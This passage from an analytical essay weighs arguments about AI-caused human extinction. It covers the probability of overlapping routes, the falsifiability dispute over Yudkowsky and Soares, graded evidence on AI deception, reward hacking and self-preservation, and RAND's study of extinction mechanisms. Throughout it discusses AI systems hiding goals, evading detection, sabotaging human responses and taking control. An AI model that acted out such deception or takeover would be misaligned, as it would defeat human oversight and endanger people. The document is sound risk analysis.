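Now suppose that all twenty need the same condition, such as a hostile AI that is free to act. The condition has a 5% chance of holding, and if it holds, each route independently has a 40% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a probability of 2%, because 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. But the chance of at least one is now:

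0.05 × (1 − 0.6²⁰) ≈ 0.05

The total can't exceed 5%, however many routes the list contains, because none of them can succeed without the condition.

| Number of routes, each at 2% | Total if independent | Total if all need the same 5% condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 5.0% |

Two people could agree on the probability of every listed route and still disagree about the total risk. If there are twenty routes at 2% each, the total could be anywhere from 2%, if either all of them happen or none do, to 40%, if no two can happen together.

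The second calculation shows why debates about single mechanisms settle little. If a critic refutes ten of the twenty routes, the total falls from 33% to 18% when the routes are independent, but stays at about 5% when they share the condition. With a shared condition, refuting mechanisms barely reduces the danger, as defenders say, and listing more of them barely increases it, as critics say. Evidence about the condition would matter much more, because the total would rise from 5% to nearly 100% if we learned that the condition held, and all twenty routes would be ruled out if we learned that it was impossible.

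The total can still be large. If the condition had a 90% chance of holding instead of 5%, and each route still had a 40% chance once it held, the total would be about 90%. Soares's view is closer to this version, and someone who disagrees with him should argue about the condition.

### What covert scenarios have in common

Stories about poisoned air, hidden sterilisation and induced mass suicide involve different causes of death but make much the same assumptions. In each, someone builds an AI far more capable than people, its goals conflict with our survival, and it gets enough freedom to act. If any of these assumptions is false, all three stories fail.

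In each story, the AI also has to avoid detection, so monitoring that could catch it preparing one of these plans might well catch it preparing the others. Some of the stories rely on the same technology, such as the molecular assemblers that Smalley thought impossible.

People can use AI as a weapon even if the AI has no hostile goals, and a society can gradually hand its economy over to machines without being deceived. These routes don't share all the assumptions of covert scenarios, so adding either one to a list of such scenarios strengthens a disjunctive argument more than adding another hidden poison would, as long as the route really could end in extinction.

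### Counting routes without double counting

The remedy is to estimate each shared condition once, and then count the cases in which at least one route succeeds:

1. For each route, write down what has to be true for it to work.
2. Put routes that need the same thing in a group, and estimate how likely that thing is before looking at the routes.
3. If a single discovery would rule out several routes, treat them as one.
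4. Estimate the chance that at least one route in each group works if its condition holds.
5. Include a line for routes that nobody has listed.
6. Combine the groups using the "or" rule.

The reader who imagined 1,000 futures has already begun to do this. She thought that a hostile AI would be free to act in 200 of them, and that in 40 of those 200 it could build devices like the ones in the story. Stories about such devices can't account for more than 40 futures in total, however many she reads. She now guesses that in 15 of the 40, at least one use of the devices would kill everyone.

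She then goes through the rest of the 200. She thinks an engineered disease would kill everyone in another 30 futures, and mass manipulation in another 10. She tentatively adds 25 for methods that nobody has described, a figure that needs its own argument. This brings the total to 80. Among the 800 futures without a hostile AI on the loose, she thinks people using AI as a weapon would cause extinction in 10, which raises the total to 90. If several methods would have worked in the same future, she counts that future once.

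Her original estimate was 100, which is close to the list's total. If the list had come to 300, she would have needed to find out whether she had left something out of her estimate or had counted some futures more than once.

She can also use the mechanics' test to check her figure for unlisted methods. She gives a friend the same list without engineered disease and asks him to fill in the numbers. If he counts the disease futures under unlisted methods, his figure for that line should be about 30 higher than it would have been with the full list. A much smaller figure would suggest that he, and perhaps she, had left too little room for unlisted methods.

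## Asking what evidence could count against the scenario

The reader who imagined 1,000 futures set aside 25 of them for methods that nobody has described. She could not run an experiment to check whether that figure should be 5 or 100, because there is nothing specific to test. Critics think much of the case for extinction from AI has the same defect, and they call it unfalsifiable. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it.

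### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unfalsifiable. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they note at the start, their critics think their work will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence, but they want a theory that also makes predictions about the weaker systems we already have. The book's theory is about what today's training methods do to an AI's goals, so it ought to have consequences for today's models. If it has none, they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

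The critics also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining away the evidence of how AI systems behave. Millions of people use these systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendly behaviour reveals little about its goals, because developers trained it to behave that way. The critics reply that anyone's friendly behaviour could be dismissed like this. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or trying to poison everyone, but the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

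The analogy is partly fair. But we find the poisoning implausible because people have shared food with colleagues very often and almost never poisoned it, and we have no such record for AIs more capable than we are. Training also makes good behaviour weaker evidence of good motives. If an office sacked everyone who didn't bring cookies, you would learn little from the cookies about who was generous, but you still wouldn't have evidence of poison. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares can use the effect of training to discount reassuring behaviour, but not to support their own theory.

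The two sides disagree about what bad behaviour by existing models shows. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of models cheating on coding tasks, flattering users and worse, and say they would expect this if AIs had alien drives. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu find everything on the list distinctly human, and count it as evidence for the opposite view. S.K., in a line-by-line reply on the forum LessWrong, answers that some quirks, such as a fascination with spirals, don't resemble any ordinary human drive. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, given what humans have done to one another. Flattery can't change anyone's confidence in either view much until both sides say how often they would expect to see it if they were right and if they were wrong.

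The investor Marc Andreessen made a shorter version of the charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how we would know we were getting into a danger zone.

This objection mainly concerns motives, and claims about mechanisms are often easier to test. Chemists can study whether a proposed device could exist without waiting for a superintelligence to build it. But the objection still applies to the fallback claim that an AI would find some method or other, which chemists can't refute. It also applies to covert scenarios, which usually need an AI that behaves well while hiding its goal, the same hypothesis as the poisoned cookies.

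### Three different complaints

People who call a claim unfalsifiable may be making any of three complaints, which need different answers: that no observation could ever refute it, that none could refute it before the catastrophe, or that its author changes it after every observation.

Survival can never refute the claim that an AI will kill everyone one day, because the claim has no deadline. If the claim is that an AI will kill everyone before 2040, anyone alive in 2040 will know it was false. Most forecasters give a probability instead of a flat prediction, and survival can't refute a probability, but it can still favour one forecaster over another. If one forecaster gave extinction before 2040 a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.01, they gave survival probabilities of 0.1 and 0.99, so survival would favour the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of about 10 to 1.

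Waiting until 2040 to see whether a scenario comes true is a poor test if the result might be extinction. Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under a heavy lorry. People can look for evidence without sending the lorry across by measuring how far the bridge sags under cars. This is more useful for a material like steel, which usually bends before it breaks, than for one like glass, which gives almost no warning.

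Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us, and "after", when it must never try because it would succeed. We can test our safety methods only before the gap, but they have to work after it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that there is any sharp gap. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut off but couldn't take over the world. If AI systems pass through a similar middle range, people will see failures and correct them. S.K. responds with AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which a company's models improve step by step, and researchers miss the moment when one goes wrong because they can't read its reasoning. Because it is a story, it can show only that gradual progress doesn't guarantee a warning. Which view is right is partly an empirical question, and the behaviour of each new generation of models is evidence about it.

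The complaint about changing the claim is directed at the author. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or that models this capable would be easy to make friendly, and then said their theories had always been compatible with these developments. The critics can't tell whether the two men reinterpreted their old claims or whether those claims had always been too vague to be wrong.

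Bayes' rule already penalises vagueness. Suppose one theory spreads its probability equally over ten outcomes, while a rival gives a probability of 0.5 to the outcome that occurs. The vague theory gave that outcome 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 5 in the rival's favour. Explaining afterwards how the outcome fits the vague theory doesn't change this ratio. An author may still revise a theory, just as a defender may sometimes replace a refuted story, but the new version should rule out something that could still be observed.

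A theory also gets little support from a prediction that everyone shares. Some people praise Yudkowsky's institute for foreseeing reward hacking, in which an AI gets its reward in a way that its designers didn't intend. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* answers that researchers knew about reward hacking before the institute existed. In a 1998 paper, for example, a simulated cyclist got a reward for riding towards a target but no penalty for riding away, and it learned to go round in circles. If the commenter is right, nearly any informed person would have expected more reward hacking, so its occurrence does little to favour the theory that AIs will kill us.

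### How much to conclude from seeing nothing

Secrecy protects a hypothesis from refutation, but it also deprives it of support. Suppose your credence that some AI is preparing a covert attack is 1%. You look for signs of a plot and see none. To keep things simple, assume that you would certainly see none if there were no plot. If a real plot would stay hidden 95% of the time, your new credence is:

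(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0095

So the probability falls only from 1% to about 0.95%. If a real plot would stay hidden 20% of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.2%. The table also includes a person who starts at 30%.

| Chance that a real plot stays hidden | Credence after seeing nothing, starting at 1% | Credence after seeing nothing, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
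| 100% | 1% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.95% | 29% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 18% |
| 20% | 0.20% | 8% |

If two people disagree about how likely a plot is but both think it would stay perfectly hidden, they can watch the world for years without getting closer to agreement. Neither is ignoring evidence, because the plot would leave none. Their starting estimates of its probability have to come from evidence about something else, such as whether AIs deceive people in experiments or whether anyone could build the devices. Requiring perfect secrecy also lowers those estimates, as any added step does.

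Seeing no signs of a plot is at least as likely when there is no plot as when there is one, so some believers are wrong to treat the absence of signs as proof that the AI is hiding its plot cleverly. A possible exception is a spotless test record, which would be slightly suspicious if harmless models often cheated in tests and a plotting model took care not to. But you would need to know how often harmless models cheat before you could treat such a record as evidence.

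Repeated checks for a plot help only if they are independent. If we start with a 1% credence that a plot exists, and each check has a 95% chance of missing it, our credence falls to about 0.6% after ten independent checks find nothing and to about 0.08% after fifty. A million friendly conversations aren't a million independent checks, because an AI that could behave well in one could probably behave well in all of them. S.K. also argues that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so even a hostile one would gain nothing from trying. If so, we would expect to see no attempts from today's models whether or not their goals conflicted with ours.

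Researchers can estimate by experiment how likely an AI's hidden goal is to go unnoticed. They can give a model a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to look for it, much as airports send staff through security with fake weapons to see how many the screeners find. If the colleagues find 16 out of 20 such goals, they miss about 20% of hidden goals of that kind. That figure would be too low for a superintelligence, which would presumably hide its goals better, but it would still be a better starting point than an author's assurance that nobody would notice.

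### Replies to the charge

Researchers can test a scenario's premises even if nobody can safely test its ending, so defenders have a good reply to the complaint about timing. For example, the ten-step story included an AI that hides its goals from its developers. Experiments on existing models can show whether they ever do this, under what conditions, and whether it becomes more common as models improve.

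Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that many of the arguments are logical rather than empirical. If a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a superhuman model might use it, even though today's models can't. The commenter adds that when researchers produce such behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour was plausible. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that deception is possible. But an argument's validity is no reason to believe its premises, and people who put the probability of extinction above 90% need to show much more than that deception is possible.

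Knowing where people disagree helps in choosing which premises to test. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down the reasoning of guests interviewed on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and classified 82% as contradictory. The guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about current facts. Yampolskiy and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, agree about the present state of the technology but not about how fast it will advance or whether we could recover from a failure.

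One podcast is a narrow sample, and guests may not hold their views for the reasons they give in an interview. Still, if the pattern is general, another report of a model misbehaving will settle less than a study of how misbehaviour changes with capability. Koçak and colleagues also found that, across all the topics they examined, speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, and critics can't test those premises until someone states them.

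Defenders also point out that forecasts of safety are hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu note that language models are far more controllable than the first ones were, because developers found problems and fixed them. But a pessimist can also expect developers to manage weak models. If optimists and pessimists make the same predictions until an AI can defeat us, nothing that happens before then favors either side.

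One serious attempt would refute the claim that no AI will ever try to kill us, but no number of peaceful years could refute the claim that one eventually will. Optimists also make some other testable claims. The three critics say that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems. A dangerous failure without any precedent in weaker models would count against that claim, and the critics should be willing to say so in advance.

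The most basic reply to the charge of unfalsifiability is that being untestable doesn't make a claim improbable. If you take a card from a shuffled pack and burn it without looking, nobody can ever check its suit, but the probability that it was a spade is still one in four. When no evidence bears on a claim, none bears on its denial either, and they can't both be improbable. The charge is therefore a reason to ask how a confident person arrived at their figure, but not a reason to set your credence near zero. We know the odds for the card because we know what is in the pack, but nobody has comparable knowledge of superintelligent AIs.

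### Grading the evidence on loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give a practical example of testing the premises in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. On the whole, they didn't grade the evidence generously, although both lead authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger safeguards on AI.

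They judged each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether the experiment measures the property it is supposed to measure. A model that recognises a test may simply have memorised it from its training data.
- Content validity is whether the experiment covers the whole property. Doing programming tasks unaided is only part of being able to act independently.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

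Three authors independently scored every study as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient on each kind, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They classed the evidence as speculative if any score was "insufficient". Otherwise, they rated the property weakly plausible or implausible if most scores were "needing caution", and highly plausible or implausible if most were "reasonable", depending on which way the evidence pointed. They then combined the studies of each property into an overall verdict and worked out how a stricter or more lenient rater might have changed it.

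| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Verdict | Stricter rater | More lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Acting independently (agency) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
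| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that there is evidence for the property, but with serious limitations. It isn't a probability, so it can't be used in Bayes' rule. The limitations are often in the design of the experiment, and no study scored "reasonable" on external validity. Lynch and colleagues, for example, gave 16 models an invented crisis to see whether they would resist being shut down. The models did act to preserve themselves, but a harmful act was the only way for them to keep their goal, so they may only have been solving the problem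 the scenario posed.

The study with the best scores found evidence against the risk. Phuong and colleagues tested models for situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances, and the models failed. Research on these premises can therefore produce evidence against the view of people who are worried, which answers the complaint that no observation could.

Situational awareness and strategic deception matter most for a covert scenario. An AI that can't tell a test from real use can't save its bad behaviour for real use, so the finding against situational awareness makes good behaviour in other tests more reassuring. But Uuk and colleagues looked only at models available up to mid-2025, which they describe as a generation behind the most capable ones. The verdict on situational awareness was also the only one that a different rater could reverse.

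Uuk and colleagues say that weak findings in current systems don't disconfirm the theoretical arguments, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable ones. Barnett and his co-authors would probably object to this. If weak findings in current systems don't disconfirm the arguments, a critic can ask why positive findings in those systems should confirm them.

For capabilities, it is reasonable to give a weak model's successes more weight than its failures. If a weak model can already deceive people, stronger ones probably can too, but a weak model's failure is little evidence of what a stronger one could do. This reasoning works less well for motives, because a model's aims could change in either direction as developers alter its training. Someone who discounts good behaviour in weak models as evidence about motives should discount bad behaviour about as much.

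The strength of the available evidence may also be limited. To find out whether an AI would really escape and copy itself across the internet, researchers would have to let it try, which responsible researchers won't do. Uuk and colleagues therefore think high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties. Like the obstacles to detailed arguments that Nielsen described, this limit would exist whether the danger was real or not, so it isn't evidence either way. The team concludes that regulators should adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk, which makes sense when they are deciding what to investigate.

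The sample probably favours positive results, because the team chose studies partly for their influence and striking findings attract more attention. Even so, no property reached "highly plausible". The team didn't combine the eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control, since nobody has a validated model of how the properties work together. They also didn't study any method of causing extinction, so their results don't show whether hidden sterilisation or poisoned air would work.

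### A checklist for covert scenarios

The checklist works best if you decide how much each observation would matter before you make it.

| Observation | Effect on credence in covert scenarios | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models deceive people in realistic tests that don't push them towards it, and other teams repeat the result | Raises it | Models without hidden aims would rarely do this |
| Models conceal more as they become more capable | Raises it | The trend bears on future systems |
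| Models behave better when they can tell that they are in a test | Raises it | Earlier good results become less reassuring |
| Inspectors miss most of the hidden goals that colleagues have planted | Little direct effect | Finding nothing in other models becomes weaker evidence of safety |
| Inspectors who find most planted goals search highly capable models and find none | Lowers it | A real hidden goal would probably have shown up |
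| More capable models deceive less, even when they seem to believe that nobody is watching | Lowers it | Concealment is then less likely in future systems |
| Systems become more powerful by small steps, and each new failure resembles an earlier one | Lowers it | People are more likely to get a warning in time |
| Scientists show that a mechanism can't work | Lowers it for every story that needs the mechanism | Other stories may be unaffected |
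| A chatbot says it is friendly, or plays a villain on request | Almost none | Its training or the request would produce this either way |
| Everything looks normal, and the supposed plot would leave no trace | None | The observation is equally probable either way |
| An author adds detail to a story, or explains afterwards why an event fits it | None | Neither is a new observation of the world |

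## Checking a mechanism against physical and biological limits

Even with no theory of superintelligence, a reader can ask whether a mechanism could kill everyone, because a disease or a machine has to work on the same planet and on the same human bodies, whoever is behind it.

### The steps between harm and extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines what has to happen after the harm begins, which stories about extinction can easily cover only briefly. In one pathway, an AI-related hazard has real effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors can't hold on or recover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence. For example, models of linked networks show how a failure in one can bring down another, so a power cut might spread to communications and then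 to food deliveries. These models support the claim that harm can spread, but they aren't evidence that nobody would survive.

The rule for "and" separates the two claims:

P(catastrophe and extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction | catastrophe)

Suppose someone gives an AI-caused catastrophe a probability of 0.2 and thinks that one in fifty such catastrophes would kill everyone. On those estimates, the probability of extinction by this route is 0.004. An author who argued carefully for the 0.2 but simply assumed that everyone would die would get a figure fifty times higher.

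Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers on the steps, so their method can find a gap in an argument but can't measure a risk. Four questions cover most of the gap between catastrophe and extinction:

1. Would the mechanism reach everyone, including isolated groups?
2. How long would it take?
3. When would people notice?
4. What could the survivors do?

It is hard for any mechanism to reach enough people to cause extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of AI and extinction, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, a mechanism would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The people who were hardest to reach might also have the most warning. Several Pacific island states kept COVID-19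 out for more than two years by closing their borders, and they would presumably try harder against something that killed nearly everyone. But a few thousand survivors scattered across the world might never find one another, so 4,000 is only a rough threshold.

The questions about time and notice are linked because a slow mechanism gives people time to respond, while a fast one has to be in place everywhere before it starts, and the preparation might give it away. Covert scenarios often assume both hidden preparation and a sudden effect, which would avoid both problems but require the most of the AI. People can also notice an effect before they identify its cause, as when doctors see that people are falling ill long before they know why.

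### RAND's study of three threats

Vermeer's team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked similar questions in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. One such scenario would refute this, so they tried to construct one on paper by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease or the climate. The table gives their findings as described by Vermeer and quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

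| Threat | Main obstacle to extinction | The team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too dispersed, and the world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't irradiate all its usable farmland | They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them afterwards | They couldn't rule it out, or tell whether it was likely |
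| Deliberate heating of the planet | The AI would have to direct chemical production on a huge scale without anyone stopping it | It is a true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

The team thought that ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would leave survivors nowhere to go. The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", which makes their study less reassuring than Vermeer's summary that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of us all. They found a mechanism that physics allows, but no reason to think that an AI could carry it out before people intervened.

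In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was still releasing a banned chemical that damages the ozone layer, about 13,000 extra tonnes of it a year. The following year, researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Vermeer's scenario would need a few hundred million tonnes of gas, more than 10,000 times that annual amount, so it should be much easier to detect. Detection can be slow, however, as the extra emissions had begun about five years before the scientists reported them.

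The team also listed four capabilities that an AI would need in any of the three scenarios:

- an objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Maintenance is easy to forget when writing an extinction story. According to The Sociable, the team thought the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, while the AI still had survivors to find. They also thought a capable attacker might combine several threats, because the survivors of one catastrophe would be less able to withstand the next.

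It is less clear that the AI would need extinction as an objective. The team argued that nobody could heat the planet this much unintentionally, because it would mean hiding the work from human observers. That assumes people could still object. An AI that was merely indifferent to us, like Russell's climate machine, could make the planet uninhabitable without having to hide the work if it already ran the world's industry.

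### Extinction after a loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, objected that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three threats. Its main complaint was that the team had used the wrong threshold, because those who take power by force seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed roughly one in 8,000 of the country's people. The Observatory argued that once an AI had taken control, it could cause extinction by any means and take centuries to do it.

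If that happened, the four questions would be much less useful, because neither isolation nor ample warning helps people who can't resist.

But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would first need some comparable means of coercion. The loss of control would also have to last, because people who regained control after ten years could stop a plan that needed a hundred. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that a claim of permanent loss needs evidence of more than a long disruption. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing a loss of control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, concealing their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

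A sceptic can also reply that critics who think RAND's list is too short should add to it. Even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and naming one workable method that RAND missed would be more persuasive than saying that one might exist.

Whether this demand is fair depends on when the extinction is supposed to happen. After a secure takeover, the method hardly matters because familiar ones would work. But if the AI takes over by killing everyone, as in stories where people die before they suspect anything, the method has to work against people who are still free to respond, so RAND asked the right question. Most covert scenarios are of this second kind, since an AI in full control would have little need for secrecy.

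### What a stop to births would look like

About 130 million babies are born each year. Suppose hidden sterilisation worked perfectly and nobody conceived a child after today. Pregnancies already under way would still produce births for some months, but doctors and fertility clinics would notice within weeks that something was wrong. Within about a year, birth registrations would have fallen almost to zero in every country that keeps them.

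At that point, nobody would have died from the sterilisation. The youngest girls would not reach the end of their childbearing years for more than four decades, and some of today's children would live into the next century. Medical researchers worldwide could spend those decades working on this one problem, with eggs, sperm and embryos that clinics had already frozen. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a population that can't reproduce isn't yet extinct, and the claim that it will go extinct depends on assumptions about biology and technology. An author who relies on sterilisation has to explain why forty years of research would fail.

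Sterilisation gradual enough to escape notice would take a very long time to cause extinction. Fertility is already falling in much of the world, so people might mistake a small extra decline for the ordinary one. But if each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would take 21 generations, or about six centuries, to fall below 4,000. The method would also have to be nearly perfect. If it missed one person in 10,000, about 800,000 people would escape it, and many of them could still have children.

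### What induced mass suicide would require

More than 700,000 people die by suicide each year, about one ten-thousandth of the world's population. A tenfold rise would kill over seven million people a year, which is still fewer than one person in a thousand, and governments and hospitals everywhere would treat it as an emergency. A hundredfold rise would more than double deaths from all causes, but births would still roughly keep pace with deaths, so the population would stop growing but hardly shrink.

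A mechanism that ended humanity this way would therefore have to go far beyond anything on record, nearly everywhere. More than two billion people don't use the internet. Even if a system could persuade 99% of people, over 80 million would be left, and they would know that something terrible had happened. Official figures often appear a year or more late, and many countries undercount suicides, but families and doctors would notice a change on this scale anyway.

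People would notice widespread sterilisation or suicide even if the cause stayed hidden for a while. Defenders of these scenarios therefore have to show that people who knew something was badly wrong would still fail to find the cause and stop it.

### Interference with the response

Defenders of a mechanism can reply that a superior opponent would interfere with the response, perhaps by falsifying records, misleading researchers, disrupting communications or setting governments against one another. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a disruption can weaken the efforts to end it. When communications fail, for instance, emergency teams find it harder to coordinate, repairs take longer, and the failure gets worse. Safeguards that look separate can also fail together if they rely on the same network. But Sienicki and Sienicki add that a response can dampen a disruption too, and that local coordination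 may survive when wider arrangements break down.

Interference would make the AI more dangerous, but also harder to hide. Midwives would notice empty maternity wards even if the AI altered the birth register, and forty years of sabotage in laboratories around the world would be evidence of a saboteur. At some point the scenario would become an open conflict, and the outcome would depend on the AI's resources and access, just as a chess engine's result depends on which pieces it starts with.

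The interference is another step that has to succeed. It may not lower the total probability by much, because an AI that could sterilise the whole world would probably be good at sabotage too. But anyone defending the mechanism who adds this step should say what the AI would have to disrupt and for how long.

### Collider disasters and the evidence of the Moon

Some mechanisms would easily satisfy all four questions if they worked, so the only issue is whether they would. Scientists have reached very different conclusions about three of them.

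In 1999 a new particle accelerator on Long Island, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), was about to start up. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how people worried that it might create a black hole, a possibility the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed as not credible. People also worried about strangelets, hypothetical particles of "strange matter" that some physicists had speculated could convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. If a collider made a dangerous strangelet, it could destroy the Earth and kill everyone, including isolated groups.

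In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Wilczek and three colleagues set out four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Two of them were that very small strangelets could last long enough to matter and that collisions in the machine could make them. Theory and data from weaker colliders suggested this was unlikely.

The case against dangerous strangelets also rests on observation. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years, and some of those collisions are like the ones in the collider. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would not have survived. Similar collisions happen in interstellar space, where the products get swept into the clouds that form new stars. A dangerous strangelet would have obvious effects there too.

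In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz pointed out a possible loophole in the argument that the Moon's survival shows colliders are safe. A collider's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could end up almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it made might fly off at close to the speed of light. The Moon's survival might therefore be weaker evidence about slow strangelets, so the three physicists looked for a natural equivalent of a collider. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which covers a larger collider, cites a safety argument that needs no assumption about how fast the strangelets would move. It also notes that the first thousand heavy-ion collisions would be enough for an initial test of the safety case's physical model.

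ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that estimates of the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Those figures differ by a factor of 500, another researcher has criticised the analysis behind them, and the safety argument could itself contain a mistake. But the Moon's survival under cosmic-ray bombardment is a good reason for all the estimates to be low. That evidence doesn't depend on the honesty of physicists, who had an interest in seeing the machine run.

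This verdict was possible because much the same thing had already happened many times in nature. The natural record is less useful for disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a finding that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. This suggests that natural disease seldom wipes out a species, but we can infer little from it about a designed disease.

### Mirror bacteria and expert review

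As far as anyone knows, mirror bacteria have never existed, so there is no natural record to check. Expert attention led people to take them more seriously than strangelets, though they sound just as far-fetched. In 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* of a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale" and called for a halt to research on mirror bacteria. In ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary of their case, the bacteria would probably resist the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and would infect animals and plants as well as people.

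What survivors could do depends on which species are dying. A disease that infects only people doesn't harm crops or livestock, so an isolated community can wait it out. Isolation would help much less if crops and wildlife were dying too.

The scientists based their argument about mirror bacteria on known facts about how immune systems recognise molecules and how bacteria get eaten, rather than on what an unfathomable intelligence might do. They didn't show that mirror bacteria would cause extinction, and they can't safely run the decisive test, because it would require making the organism they are worried about. A reader who had dismissed the idea because it was strange should still raise their credence after such a review, though by less than if someone had observed the harm.

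### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

Experts have reached no such agreement about the molecular assemblers that grey goo would need. Smalley argued that a tool made of atoms would be too thick to place single atoms precisely, and that the atoms would stick to it. Drexler answered that his designs didn't need such tools, and that living cells already build large molecules piece by piece. Smalley replied that cells do this in water and can make only certain materials. In 2023 a physicist writing as titotal reviewed the published research and found that experimenters were still very far from building molecular assemblers.

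In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tiny self-copying machines already exist, since algae are microscopic, run on sunlight, and can double their numbers in less than a day. They think engineers could do far better than nature, because evolution has trouble reaching designs that aren't useful at every stage and builds mostly with proteins, which fold under forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. They cite a 1998 design by Rob Freitas for an artificial red blood cell that would, in theory, deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real one of the same volume. They accept that this exact design might not work, but argue that engineers need only one design that does.

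The algae are good evidence that microscopic machines can copy themselves, but not that a machine built from something like diamond could do so by placing atoms one by one, which is what Smalley disputed. Algae have been multiplying for more than a billion years without consuming the planet, because they run short of nutrients and other organisms eat them. A designed machine might escape those limits, but a defender of the mechanism would have to show how.

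Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the information in the world's books could fit into a speck of dust. They rightly regard this as a success for reasoning from physical limits. But more than sixty years later, after a whole industry had worked on the problem, the memory card they use for comparison stores 1/57 as much in a larger space. Feynman's calculation was a good guide to what was possible, but not to how long the work would take.

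They themselves separate the two questions, saying that a technology can be physically possible even if early smarter-than-human AIs can't build it. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could build it, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and don't expect the experiments to take very long. If they are wrong about that, an AI would have to spend years in laboratories, where people would have more chances to notice it.

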